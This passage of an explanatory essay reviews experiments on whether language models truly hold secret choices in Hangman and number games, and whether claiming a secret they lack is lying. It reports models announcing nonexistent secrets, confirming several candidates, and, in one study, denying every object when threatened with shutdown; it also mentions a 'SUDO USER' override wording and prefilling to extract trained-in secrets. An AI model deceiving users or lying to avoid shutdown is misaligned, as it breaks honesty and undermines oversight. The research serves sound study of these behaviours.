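Comparing branches is one case of the former, and it can happen without an experimenter. Suppose a teacher sets up one simulated patient and two students question it in separate windows. If the model postpones choosing the illness, each student may have a coherent conversation, yet the two may arrive at different illnesses. In the number game, two guessers who start from the same opening and play against the host that postpones its choice end up with the same number only a quarter of the time.

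The secret may also have to match a fact. Suppose the number is printed on a card in a closed box, and the host saw the card but has no record of it. If the host postpones its choice, its final number matches the card in one game out of four. Even its answer to "Is it 1?" is right only 62.5% of the time. Always answering no would be right 75% of the time, which is the limit given by the repaired theorem. A seller's lowest acceptable price is often tied to a fact in this way, such as what the car's owner told the agent.

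To check the choice, a third party needs a record from outside the transcript. A referee could privately ask the host for the number before the first question and compare it with the number given at the end. The postponing host would pass this check a quarter of the time. If the referee waited until the host had ruled out two numbers, the host would pass half the time. With a stateless model, the referee can ask the question in a copy of the game.

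It is harder to be sure that the secret is independent of the other player, because nothing forces a host who postpones the choice to use the fair probabilities. A host in the number game could say no until only one number is left, so a guesser who asks about the numbers one by one would always need four questions instead of an average of two and a half. The transcript of any one such game would look normal.

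A model can break independence without trying to win, because the user's question is part of its input when it picks the answer. For example, an agreeable host might say yes to the opening question half the time, whichever number the guesser names. Over many new games, a committed host's rates of yes for 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the opening question must add up to 1. The agreeable host's rates add up to 2, so no method of choosing a number in advance could produce them. A model also may not hit the right probabilities by itself. Baldelli and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that language models have trouble choosing evenly among options even when nobody is asking leading questions.

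## Experiments that ask about the secret on several branches

If a host picks a number before the first question, the rates at which it answers yes to each possible number must add up to 1. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) computed this sum for 17 language models in *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*. The models, released between May 2024 and April 2025, are all old by now, but none of the later experiments described below covers as many.

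### Adding up the yes answers

The user first asked the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, and the model replied that it had thought of one. The researchers then asked whether the number was, say, 7, and told the model to answer only yes or no. They asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times at temperature 1, starting again from the same two messages each time, so each model gave 2,000 answers.

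| Sum of the ten yes rates | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-4o mini (July 2024), GPT-4o (May 2024 and November 2024 versions), GPT-4.1 (April 2025), Qwen2.5 7B and 72B (September 2024), DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) |
| under 0.05 | o1-mini (September 2024), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), QwQ-32B (March 2025), o4-mini (April 2025) |
| 0.205 | o3-mini (January 2025) |
| 0.465 | Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) |
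| 0.640 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) |
| 0.980 | Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) |
| 1.085 | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) |
| 1.195 | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) |

Seven models produced no "yes" in 2,000 answers, and another four produced almost none. The "yes" answers were most often to 7, which is also a popular choice among people.

If all ten numbers are equally likely, "no" is the right answer to each question nine times out of ten, so a model that always picks the most likely answer will output "no" for all ten. At temperature 1, however, a model sometimes gives less likely answers, and one whose probabilities matched the game would have answered "yes" about 200 times.

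The August 2024 version of GPT-4o did much better with the numbers 1 to 10, but this looks like a coincidence. Its sum was 1.085, which is close enough to 1, because chance would typically move the sum by about 0.07 in an experiment of this size for a host that picks evenly. However, a host that had picked a number would score about 1 in every range, and Huang and colleagues got very different sums when they tried this model with other ranges. With 1 to 3 the sum was 2.18, which means that the model said yes to each number 73% of the time on average. With 1 to 9 it was 2.03, with 1 to 20 it was 0.08, and with 1 to 30 the model never said yes.

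Even a reliable sum of 1 would not show that the model had chosen a number, because a host that postpones its choice and then chooses with the right probabilities also gets 1. Huang and colleagues suggest that the sum could detect a machine in a Turing test, but it would not detect one that postponed its choice in this way.

Another problem is that the researchers wrote the model's acknowledgement themselves. The line "Got it! I've thought of an integer between 1 and 10" was part of a fixed script, so all 2,000 trials were branches of one game, with the model in the same state at the start of each. If that state had fixed the number as 7, the model would have said yes to 7 in all 200 trials that asked about it, and no to every other number. Suppose a model instead says yes to 7 in 40% of the trials that ask about it, and its yes rates for the other numbers add up to 60%. Its yes rates sum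 to exactly 1, but they show that the opening text had not fixed a number. The same rates would be unremarkable in people, because each trial would be a new game with a new choice.

The five models that write reasoning text before they reply (the three o-series models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1) could still pick a number after seeing the question and then compare it with the number asked about. A number picked that way lasts for only one answer on one branch.

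The script also leaves open whether these models would have claimed on their own to have thought of a number. Huang and colleagues write that the experiment demonstrates models making "false promises", but the researchers supplied the promise. The scripting makes no difference to the later answers. The Hangman chats from November 2025 are better evidence that models make such claims themselves, because GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all announced a secret word in unscripted replies.

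### Contradictions in longer games

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues told a model to think of an object and then asked it up to 250 questions comparing that object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The questions covered volume, length, weight, density and hardness, and drew on 60 reference objects, from a coffee bean to the Great Pyramid. A game ended when the model contradicted itself, for example by answering that its object was larger than a car and smaller than a soccer ball.

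GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 of its games, after 41 questions on average. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached an average of 75 questions, and in 27 of its 200 games it answered all 250 questions without a contradiction.

As in Evil Hangman, a host without a secret can avoid contradictions, here by tracking ten limits, two for each of five properties. For weight, the limits are the heaviest thing that its object is supposed to outweigh and the lightest thing that is supposed to outweigh its object. The host can work out all ten from the transcript, so the game mostly measures how well a model checks its new answers against its old ones. Huang and colleagues expected a model with no object in mind to depend on such checking, and they take the larger model's better results as support for this.

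Models did far better in a shorter game with a list of possible answers. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) gave a model 80 to 100 nouns, along with each noun's categories, and told it to choose one secretly. A program then asked up to 20 questions, such as whether the word was a type of mammal, before guessing. Some of the questions were traps with only one possible answer. About one category question in ten concerned a category that only ruled-out words belonged to, and another one in ten concerned a category that all the remaining words shared.

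Among Google's models of early 2025, the more expensive ones contradicted themselves less often. Gemini 2.0 Pro completed 95.5% of its games without a contradiction, Gemini 2.0 Flash 91.2% and Flash-Lite 82.5%. Badola and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, GPT-4o from November 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 also did well at this game.

But a model could lose only by contradicting itself. If its answers had ruled out every word except "chihuahua", it had to say yes when the program guessed "chihuahua", whatever it might have chosen at the beginning. A version of Evil Hangman for nouns would win every game, so even a score of 95.5% doesn't show that the model had chosen a word.

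### A number trick with and without written reasoning

For their third experiment, Huang and colleagues adapted a mind-reading trick. The user asks the model to think of four numbers from 1 to 10 and then to copy, move and remove them mentally. Suppose the numbers are 3, 8, 5 and 7. Repeating them gives 3 8 5 7 3 8 5 7, and moving the first two to the end gives 5 7 3 8 5 7 3 8. The player then inserts the first three anywhere in the middle, so the row begins and ends with 8. After the player sets the first 8 aside, several more moves and removals always leave the last 8 as the only number in the row. The trick works with any four numbers.

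At the end, the model had to name both the number it had set aside and the one left over, and the researchers counted the answer as correct if the two matched. They had again scripted all the earlier replies, including the claim to have four numbers.

Eleven models gave scorable answers without written reasoning. Llama 3.1 405B named matching numbers in 39 of 150 trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 20, and the other nine in 0 to 8. Two random numbers from 1 to 10 would match in about 15 trials, so these nine matched less often than chance, perhaps because a model tends not to repeat a number it has just written. GPT-4.1 received no score because it often replied that the numbers were missing. Huang and colleagues count this reply as an error, although it accurately describes the text the model was given.

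Results improved when the models reasoned in writing before answering. Most ordinary models prompted to work step by step succeeded in 17% to 33% of trials. Of the models trained to write reasoning text, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials, o3-mini in 145, QwQ-32B in 135, o1-mini in 75 and o4-mini in 54.

DeepSeek-R1 could have earned its perfect score without keeping four numbers in mind from the start. It wrote its reasoning after the last question, when the whole list of instructions was in the transcript. It could then have chosen four numbers, written out every step and reported the result, or noticed that the two numbers always match and named any number twice. Huang and colleagues accept that written reasoning gets around the missing memory without supplying it. The habit of choosing 7 also reappeared, accounting for about two thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini.

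The scores in the original 2025 version of the paper were much lower, with 59 correct trials for DeepSeek-R1 and 3 for o3-mini. The instructions in that version included one removal too many, so following them exactly would have left no number. The January 2026 revision corrects the count, which probably explains much of the improvement.

### Asking for the word and for its rivals

Baldelli and colleagues let the models write their own replies from the first turn. They tested four models released in 2025, two from the GPT-OSS family and two from Qwen3. In the plain version of the test, the researchers discarded each model's reasoning text after every turn, so the model could see only the transcript. A simple program played the other side. As a Hangman player, it favoured common letters, with some randomness. As a trainee doctor, it asked the simulated patient about symptoms such as a cough.

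After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into one branch for revealing the secret and five for asking about candidates. One candidate was the revealed secret, and the other four were words or illnesses that fitted the conversation equally well. The candidates came from a word list or a medical dataset, and the researchers used a language model to generate more when there were too few.

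Suppose the guesser has tried "D", "A" and "O", and the board shows six letters with an "A" in third place. "Planet", "quartz", "branch", "frames" and "clause" all fit. If the model reveals "planet" on the first branch, there are four possible outcomes on the others:

| Outcome | Is it "planet"? | Is it one of the other four? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent | yes | no to all four |
| Over-confirmation | yes | yes to at least one |
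| State substitution | no | yes to at least one |
| All denial | no | no to all four |

Before applying this scheme, the researchers checked for leakage, meaning that the secret had already appeared in the transcript. They also counted those games as failures, because a host that has revealed its word is no longer keeping a secret, even if it answers every question correctly.

They ran 50 games for each model and task. The plain models passed in only a small share of them:

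| Model | Hangman | Simulated patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 26% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 12% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 14% |

Some of these passes could be luck. Take a host with no secret that says yes to each candidate with the same probability $p$, independently on every branch. It passes if it confirms the word it revealed and denies the other four, which happens with probability

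$$p(1-p)^4$$

This is largest when $p$ is 1/5, at about 8%, or four games in 50. The best Hangman scores were 12%, or six games, so luck could account for them.

GPT-OSS 120B passed 26% of its games as a patient, which is too high for this explanation, but a favourite secret could produce that score. A model that has chosen nothing might lean towards sarcoidosis with a probability of 60% and towards each of four other illnesses with 10%. If it uses these probabilities both to reveal an illness and to confirm or deny each one, it passes about 25% of the time. GPT-OSS 120B did favour sarcoidosis, though Baldelli and colleagues don't test whether this is why it scored higher. A favourite doesn't help a model that denies everything. GPT-OSS 20B very often revealed primary biliary cholangitis, a rare liver disease, but passed only one patient game in 50.

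A pass doesn't prove commitment, because all the branches share the same first four turns. Failures are more informative, because a model whose answers were determined by "planet" would not also confirm "quartz". The questions were not too hard for the models, since GPT-OSS 120B passed nearly every Hangman game once it had private notes.

Baldelli and colleagues also split GPT-OSS 120B's Hangman games after two, six and eight turns, but the timing made little difference. The plain model passed between 8% and 18% of the time, and over-confirmation remained its most common failure.

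### Why models agree too much or deny everything

Over-confirmation and all denial match the two ways the number-guessing sums went wrong. If a model confirms several candidates, its yes rates add up to more than 1, as GPT-4o's did with the numbers 1 to 3. If it denies every candidate, its yes rates are near 0, as they were for most of the models with the numbers 1 to 10.

GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words in Hangman, but as a patient it tended to deny every illness. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that it is more "comfortable" making up a secret in Hangman, which describes the difference without explaining it. They also found that Qwen3 32B frequently leaked its illness, and they attribute this to training that rewards openness and helpfulness, though their experiment doesn't test this. The instructions may have contributed, since they invited the patient to add a running summary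 after each answer, which gave the model more opportunities to name the illness.

If a model denies every candidate, it may have no secret to confirm, or it may have one and deny it. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar branch test and counts denial of all candidates as deception. The models chose from lists of three to five objects, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and had to write their choice in a labelled field at every turn. The field stayed in the conversation history the model received, so the model had a written record of its choice, although the game treated the choice as hidden from the guesser.

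Marioriyad and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B at temperature 0. With no penalty for being found out, none of the models denied every object in any game. The researchers then told each model that it would lose if it confirmed a correct guess, and that a losing model would be "immediately terminated and shut down". Under this threat, Qwen3 235B denied every object in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o still never did.

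The object was written in the text, so the lack of a choice can't explain these denials. The model might have kept "apple" in the field and denied it, or it might have written a different object on the branch that asked about apples. Either would break an existing commitment. When a plain model in the Hangman test denies all five words, the transcript contains no secret word that it could have committed to. Both experiments produce the same pattern of answers, so an investigator also needs to know what text the model received to tell the two cases apart.

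### Tests on newer models

Shkolnikov's September 2026 study used Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which seem to be the most recent models in a published test of this kind. The game is based on one in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The prompt lists ten numbered options and tells the model to choose one secretly. The model's reply, "DONE", is scripted, as in the number-guessing experiment. Later the model has to name its choice.

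Shkolnikov read the probability of each answer directly from the model's scores, which avoids the sampling error of a few hundred trials. When told only to choose, the model spread the probability over the ten options. When the instructions also named option 8 as the secret choice, that option received about 99.9% of the probability. Both models also gave the number listed under that option in all 160 cases when asked for it.

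In another variation, the model drew an option at random and Shkolnikov added the result to the conversation. The model's later preference matched the option it had drawn on about 99% of branches. These models therefore reliably kept to a choice that was in their input, whether it came from the instructions or from their own earlier output.

There appear to be no published branch tests of GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. Earlier results give little reason to expect a newer model to pass just because it is more capable. GPT-4.1 had a sum of 0 in the number game, while an older version of GPT-4o had 1.085, and Qwen3 235B passed no more Hangman games than GPT-OSS 120B, a model about half its size. A newer model might judge its yes rates better, or admit that it has no word. A useful test would have to record whether the service keeps the model's reasoning text between turns.

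## Whether a choice can be held inside the network without being written down

The models in Shkolnikov's test kept to a secret choice when it was somewhere in their input. A person can think of a number without writing it down, and a network's internal numbers might hold a secret in a similar way. For this to work in Hangman, the model would have to settle on a word without producing a token that gives it away, and settle on different words in different games. Its internal numbers would have to represent the word, and when the guesser asks about a letter several turns later, the network would have to retrieve the word from those numbers and answer accordingly. Experiments provide some evidence that networks can represent and retrieve unwritten words, but settling on a different word in each game is much harder.

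### Where a random choice could come from

The random draws that select tokens happen outside the network. They come from a pseudo-random generator, which, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes, is deterministic. It produces the same sequence of draws whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed.

The network receives only the selected tokens, so any word it represents is the same in every game with the same text so far. Shkolnikov describes the missing element as a run-specific choice. The word could still vary with the model's own phrasing. At temperature 1, a model might write "I've got one!" in one game and "Okay, I'm thinking of a word" in another, and a network could in principle compute a different word from each. But each phrase is in its game's transcript, so anyone who can run the same model on that transcript could recover the word.

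Models also have strong habits when they choose. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) asked six models for random numbers at various temperatures. For the range from 1 to 5, Microsoft's Phi-4 gave only 3 or 4. A researcher who found a 3 in Phi-4's internal numbers during a game would learn very little about that particular game, because the 3 could simply reflect this habit.

### Asking for the choice after every turn

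Luo and colleagues tested whether a model's secret choice stays the same by asking for it after every turn. One model secretly chose from a list of ten options, either numbers between 0 and 99 or named entities, and another model asked it yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked for the chosen option's position in the list, from 0 to 9. The main game continued without this question. The drift rate is the number of times the reported option changed, divided by the number of turns.

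| Model | Drift rate, numbers | Drift rate, entities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

In nearly every game, the named option changed at least once. In the number game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning named a different option every time. A host that picked at random from all ten options at every turn would change its answer only 90% of the time.

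Sampling can't explain why the non-reasoning models changed their answers, because the researchers ran them at temperature 0. (They couldn't do this for some of the reasoning versions, including Claude's.) The answers changed because the conversation had grown by a question and a reply. A model sometimes has to change its answer to stay consistent. If it names 35 in the copy and then says in the main game that its number is even, it has to name a different number next time. GPT-4o's results in the number game fit this pattern. It changed the number it named on 43% of turns, but another model, acting as judge, found no contradictions in its answers.

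Luo and colleagues suggest that reasoning increases drift in the number game because models overthink a simple task, but Claude drifted less with reasoning. A simpler explanation for the increase could be that the software dropped the reasoning text from earlier turns. The model may then have picked a new number in its reasoning on every branch, much as Gemini switched from GALAXY to JUNGLE.

To reduce the drift, the researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on 1,009 dialogues from the number game, penalizing it whenever its probabilities for the ten options moved away from those at the first probe. This lowered the drift rate from 37% to 14%, although the named option still changed at least once in 95% of games. The judge found contradictions in every game both before and after this training. Training the model directly on its replies to the probe instead cut contradictions to 14% of games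 but left the drift rate at 32%.

A model can avoid the penalty by naming the same option every time, whatever it has told the guesser. A lower drift rate therefore doesn't mean that the model has started basing its answers on that option.

### A changed answer without a changed belief

Luo and colleagues treat each reply to the probe as a reading of the model's internal belief and conclude that the belief drifts. Shkolnikov calls this mistake deferred commitment, which means taking a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. Because asking about the choice changes the model's state, the reply shows only which option the model favours once asked.

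Shkolnikov illustrates this with a game that runs at temperature 0 until the final answer, which is sampled at a higher temperature. If three such games end with the answers 3, 7 and 1, none of them could have contained its own number beforehand, because all three had the same text, and therefore the same internal state, until the last reply.

Shkolnikov tested Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 on a version of the number game in which the acknowledgement and all the answers were scripted. Two of the five questions narrowed the ten options to option 8, while the other three applied to every option. When the models were told only to choose, their replies drifted from probe to probe, much as in the earlier study, but the drift rate fell to essentially zero when they were told that the secret was option 8. By the end of the game, only option 8 fitted the scripted answers, so a model that named it then might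 have worked it out from the transcript.

The probe's original instructions told the model that a "SUDO USER" would ask for the index, and that it should then set aside all its other instructions. After correcting an error in the analysis, Shkolnikov found that this wording changed the replies mainly when the model had no established choice. Asking the models for a reason was no more revealing. Once the software had added the selected option to the conversation, the models gave reasons for it, even though random sampling had picked it.

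The claim that no run-specific choice existed follows from how the network works and needs no measurement. The measurements also show that these two models had no overwhelming shared favourite, at least for the one list of ten numbers tested. The earlier results still count against a private commitment, because a model whose answers all depended on one option should have named that option each time. But they don't show that a belief was present at the start and later changed.

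### The number game at temperature 0

In a LessWrong post, Peter Kuhn used a similar test, based on an idea from Gunnar Zarncke, to argue about consciousness. At temperature 0, a Mistral model generated the claim that it had secretly chosen a whole number between 1 and 100. On one branch of the conversation, its first answer put the number above 50, but on another, which began with a different question, it put the number at 50 or below. Kuhn got the same result with Claude Opus 4.6.

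Kuhn argues that the model was playing the part of someone who had thought of a number, since its announcement didn't describe anything inside the model. On this view, a model's reports of experiences also imitate human text, and the result should strongly incline people to deny that the model is conscious.

Some commenters replied that the model only lacked a memory. One compared it to a person who wakes up remembering nothing of yesterday and reads in a transcript that they had chosen a number. The comparison fits a reasoning model whose earlier reasoning the application has deleted. It fits the Mistral game less well, because the network's later computations can use the internal numbers it computed at the announcement. If the network had chosen 37 there, that choice would have been available later.

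Others argued that the network may have no way to pick a number at random without sampling a token. But the test didn't require a random number. A model that chose 37 in every game would have passed, just as a Hangman host can use the word PYTHON every time.

The network may also have represented a number but been unable to use it. One commenter noted that this could happen if the number appeared only in a late layer. At later positions in the text, a layer can use only what the layers below it computed at earlier positions, so a number that first appears near the top is available to just a few layers. Those layers might be able to repeat the number but not work out whether it is above 50.

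According to a further reply, choosing a number and looking it up later should be easy for such a network, but current training does little to encourage this. That seems the most likely explanation. In training text, "I've thought of a number" is usually followed by sensible answers, and a model can produce such answers by postponing the choice.

One commenter proposed repeating the test at temperature 1 with a fixed seed. This would make the conversation repeatable, but it wouldn't create a secret. In the game with the numbers 1 to 4, a postponing host might say yes to the opening question whenever the random draw falls below 1/4. With the same seed and the same number of earlier draws, the draw is identical on all four branches. The host then confirms all four numbers a quarter of the time and denies all four the rest of the time, so it never confirms exactly one.

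Zarncke commented that the experiment no longer seemed to reveal much about consciousness. Other commenters pointed out that people also make up accounts of what they were thinking. Kuhn expected reasoning models to pass by writing the number down and regarded this as cheating. But a model that always settled on 37 would pass without writing anything, and few people would take that as a sign of consciousness. Failing the test is weak evidence against consciousness for the same reason.

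### Words that the network represents but doesn't write

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in the vocabulary, the tool finds a pattern of internal numbers that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. The researchers average this effect over a thousand texts so the pattern doesn't depend on any one context. Applying the lens at one position in a conversation gives a ranked list of words that the model is ready to use.

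In the experiment closest to a guessing game, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" stood out in the readings just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the pattern for rugby, the model named rugby. Across fourteen categories, such replacements put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

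The model's answer therefore depends on the pattern. But the researchers took the reading immediately before the answer and replaced the pattern at every position, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had already chosen soccer when it read the instruction to think of a sport. The lens also tended to rank the possible answers in the same order as the model's probabilities, which looks more like a set of preferences than a single choice.

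In other experiments, the model represented a concept while it wrote about something else. The researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and the lens showed "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared in some layers and "seven" in later ones. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, also describes Claude writing a rhyming couplet. Claude's internal numbers represent the planned rhyme word at the start of the line, and replacing that word changes the whole line.

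The rhyme word resembles a Hangman secret because the model picks it in advance and fits later words to it. But the model has to hold it for only one line before writing it down. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* also says we should expect networks to have some kind of working memory for intermediate steps, though perhaps without all the properties the researchers attribute to it.

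A model can also sometimes retrieve a concept from its earlier internal numbers. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as Claude's reply, and on the next turn Claude described the word as an accident. When they repeated the conversation with the pattern for "bread" added to the internal numbers from before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. The visible text before Claude's explanation was the same in both cases, so the added pattern must have caused the difference.

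*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named a concept added to their internal activations only about 20% of the time, even when the researchers chose a suitable layer and strength.

The researchers themselves created the difference between runs by adding a pattern to one run and not to another with the same text. A chat service could perhaps give each game its own secret word in this way. But it would have to store the pattern, or a record of which pattern to add, between turns, which would be a form of private note-keeping.

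### Answers that settle before they appear

A model's preference can also become stable some time before the visible answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, gave Qwen3-4B simple tasks, such as saying whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model had to write five lines and put its verdict at the end. Before the verdict appeared, the researchers repeatedly compared the probabilities of the two possible verdicts:

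$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

A value of 2 means that "yes" has a probability of about 88% when only the two verdicts are considered, and a value of −2 means the same for "no". The researchers counted the model as committed from the point where its eventual verdict reached this level and then stayed ahead until the model wrote it. In three versions of the even-sum task, this happened 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict on average. In a task that compared two sums, it happened 31 tokens before. The model sometimes committed early to a wrong verdict.

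Restarting the model at temperature 0 from the middle of its reply can't show whether it had already settled on a verdict. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model will always reproduce the rest of the reply, even if the two verdicts were almost equally likely at the point where it restarted. For the same reason, if the model names the same secret word after such a restart, that doesn't show it had already chosen the word.

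In this study, commitment means a stable preference for one verdict, not a private choice that governs later answers. The four numbers determine whether their sum is even, so the model works out an answer instead of picking a secret. Zhang and colleagues found that directly changing the network's internal numbers moved $\delta$ without reliably changing the verdict, and they don't claim that the preference they measured controls what the model writes.

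### Secrets that training puts into the weights

Training can give a model a secret that isn't written anywhere in the conversation. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to play Taboo, a game in which one player gives hints about a word without saying it. Each version had its own secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", which never appeared in the training dialogues or the prompt. When the researchers asked for hints about any word, the trained models used their secret words about as reliably as an ordinary model that had the word in its instructions.

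Researchers can often find such words in the network's internal numbers. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined 21 Taboo models at the formatting tokens that open each reply, and compared them with the original model at the same positions. The method grouped similar internal states and, for each group that appeared only after training, ranked possible words. In 17 of the 21 models, the secret word was among the top four for at least one group, including 12 models where it ranked first.

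*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared versions of the same model that had different secret words ("moon", "ship" and "snow"). Every version read the same user message, and a tool described its internal states in words as it read. These descriptions included the version's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time, depending on the underlying model, and one of the other versions' words less than 3% of the time.

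Models with different weights can therefore have different secrets even when the text is identical. But a chat service normally runs many games on the same weights, so the model has the same secret in every game, like the host who always uses PYTHON. A guesser who has played before may know it.

The guesser may not even need a previous game. Cywiński and colleagues found that one of the most effective methods was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. This works without access to the model's internal numbers.

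### What would count as finding a hidden choice

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, sets out standards for testing whether a model represents options it didn't select, and these standards also apply to secret words. A researcher might decode "planet" from the model's internal numbers even though the model doesn't use it to answer. The decoder might also be inferring the word from other information. In one of Sion's experiments, a decoder could potentially identify the unchosen option by elimination if it could tell which one the model had chosen. A later experiment prevented this, and the decoder was then right 52% of the time, not clearly better than guessing between two options. Sion leaves open whether the model represented the unchosen option, because a different tool might have detected it.

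In Hangman, the researcher would have to take the reading right after the announcement, before the guesser asks anything. The reading should predict the word better than a guess based on the number of blanks and the words the model picks most often. The same word would also have to fit the answers on every branch of the guesser's questions.

The researcher could then replace "planet" with "quartz" in the internal numbers at the announcement and change nothing after it. If the represented word governs the answers, the model should accept a "Q" and reject a "P". The sport experiment came close, but it replaced the pattern at every position and asked the model only to name its choice.

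Even a successful replacement wouldn't show that the model had made a new choice for that game, since "planet" might be its word every time. The researcher would also have to find different words in different games. With fixed weights, the word can vary only with the text or with something the software adds from outside.

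## Whether a faked commitment is a lie

If someone says "I've thought of a word" when they haven't, and then lets another player guess it, most of us would say that they lied, or at least cheated. A chat model can also say this without having chosen a word, and Baldelli and colleagues accuse the commercial models they tested of "deceptive compliance". Whether the accusation is fair depends on what the model knew and intended when it made the claim, which is much harder to find out than whether it had chosen a word.

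### Lying, misleading and making things up

Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional one with four conditions. A liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. By this definition, a true statement can be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade turns out to be there.

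People can also deceive each other without lying, by saying something true. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before.

Other false statements involve no attempt to hide the truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for what people say without caring whether it is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to steer someone away from it. In the study of memory disorders, confabulation is when patients fill gaps in their memory with invented events and believe them. In make-believe, everyone knows that the words aren't meant literally, as when a child offers someone tea from an empty pot.

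### The case for calling it a lie

For Hangman, the traditional definition suggests an argument with four premises:

1. "I have thought of a word" is an assertion, not a line in a play.
2. It is false.
3. The model represents it as false at the time.
4. The model makes it in order to get the guesser to believe it.

The definition doesn't need the second premise, as the case of Sartre's prisoner shows, but if the premise were false there would be little to complain about. It seems easy to establish for GPT-5.1, which announced that it was thinking of a five-letter word without having written any reasoning text. The guesser takes that sentence to mean that one word will decide the answers, which is a reply to the objection that, for a network, "thinking of a word" can only mean leaning strongly towards one.

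Gemini 3's announcement was true in a narrow sense, because the model had just picked GALAXY in its reasoning. If it deceived anyone, it did so as Mary did, with a true statement that suggested something false, in this case that the model would still have the word on the next turn. But Mary knew about the date, whereas Gemini's reasoning summary referred to keeping track of the word internally. If the summary is reliable, this was closer to an honest mistake about its own memory.

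The third premise is harder to defend. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and his co-authors list three reasons why a person might say something false: they believe it, they want to deceive, or they tend to make things up for no particular purpose. They argue that only the last applies directly to a chat model, because it makes little sense to speak literally of a model's beliefs or intentions. A model can still play a character that has them. On this view, the character in a game of Hangman is a host who has thought of a word. The host's announcement is true within the story, so the character isn't lying either, even though the announcement is false as a description of the software.

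Even if models do have something like beliefs, one can still doubt the premise. GPT-5.1 can explain, when asked, that it has nowhere to store a word, so the information is somewhere in its weights. A lie would require the model to have drawn on that information when it wrote the announcement. People often fail to apply what they know in general. Someone may know that they always underestimate how long a job will take, but nobody calls their next optimistic estimate a lie for that reason.

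Some philosophers use a weaker definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Carson holds that a speaker can lie without believing the statement to be false, as long as they don't believe it to be true. Seana Shiffrin similarly counts people as liars if they assert something without qualification while having no view on whether it is true. A model that says it has chosen a word, without any information about whether it has, might meet this weaker definition, but only if it is capable of having beliefs. A fortune cookie doesn't believe what is printed in it either, but it isn't lying. Having no view is a fault only in a speaker that could have had one, so the weaker definition still depends on the disputed question of whether models have beliefs at all.

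The fourth premise requires an intention. Shkolnikov defines deceit as an output that misrepresents what the system knows, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective, which may come from outside the system. As an example without intent, he describes a program that states whether it will trade on insider information and whether it will admit this, deciding each answer by a separate coin toss. A quarter of the time, it states that it will make the trade and not admit it. This looks deceitful, but the output comes from the coin tosses and not from an intent to mislead anyone.

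A model's claim to have chosen a secret word may have a similarly innocent origin. The text that models learn from includes many such claims by human hosts, most of whom did have a word. A model that imitates them produces a sentence that was usually true when people wrote it.

However, chat models are trained further, with developers rewarding some replies over others. Baldelli and colleagues, citing earlier research, attribute the lack of upfront admissions to this training, which they say rewards bluffing over abstaining. If raters preferred a confident opening because they believed it, their false belief helped to produce the behaviour. That would be the closest thing to an intention to mislead that one could reasonably look for in a model, but the Hangman study doesn't test for it.

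The argument fails even without the fourth premise. Many philosophers now think that lying requires no intention to deceive. Their standard example is a witness who gives false evidence out of fear of the defendant, without hoping or expecting that anyone in court will believe it. But the witness knows what happened, so the third premise is still needed.

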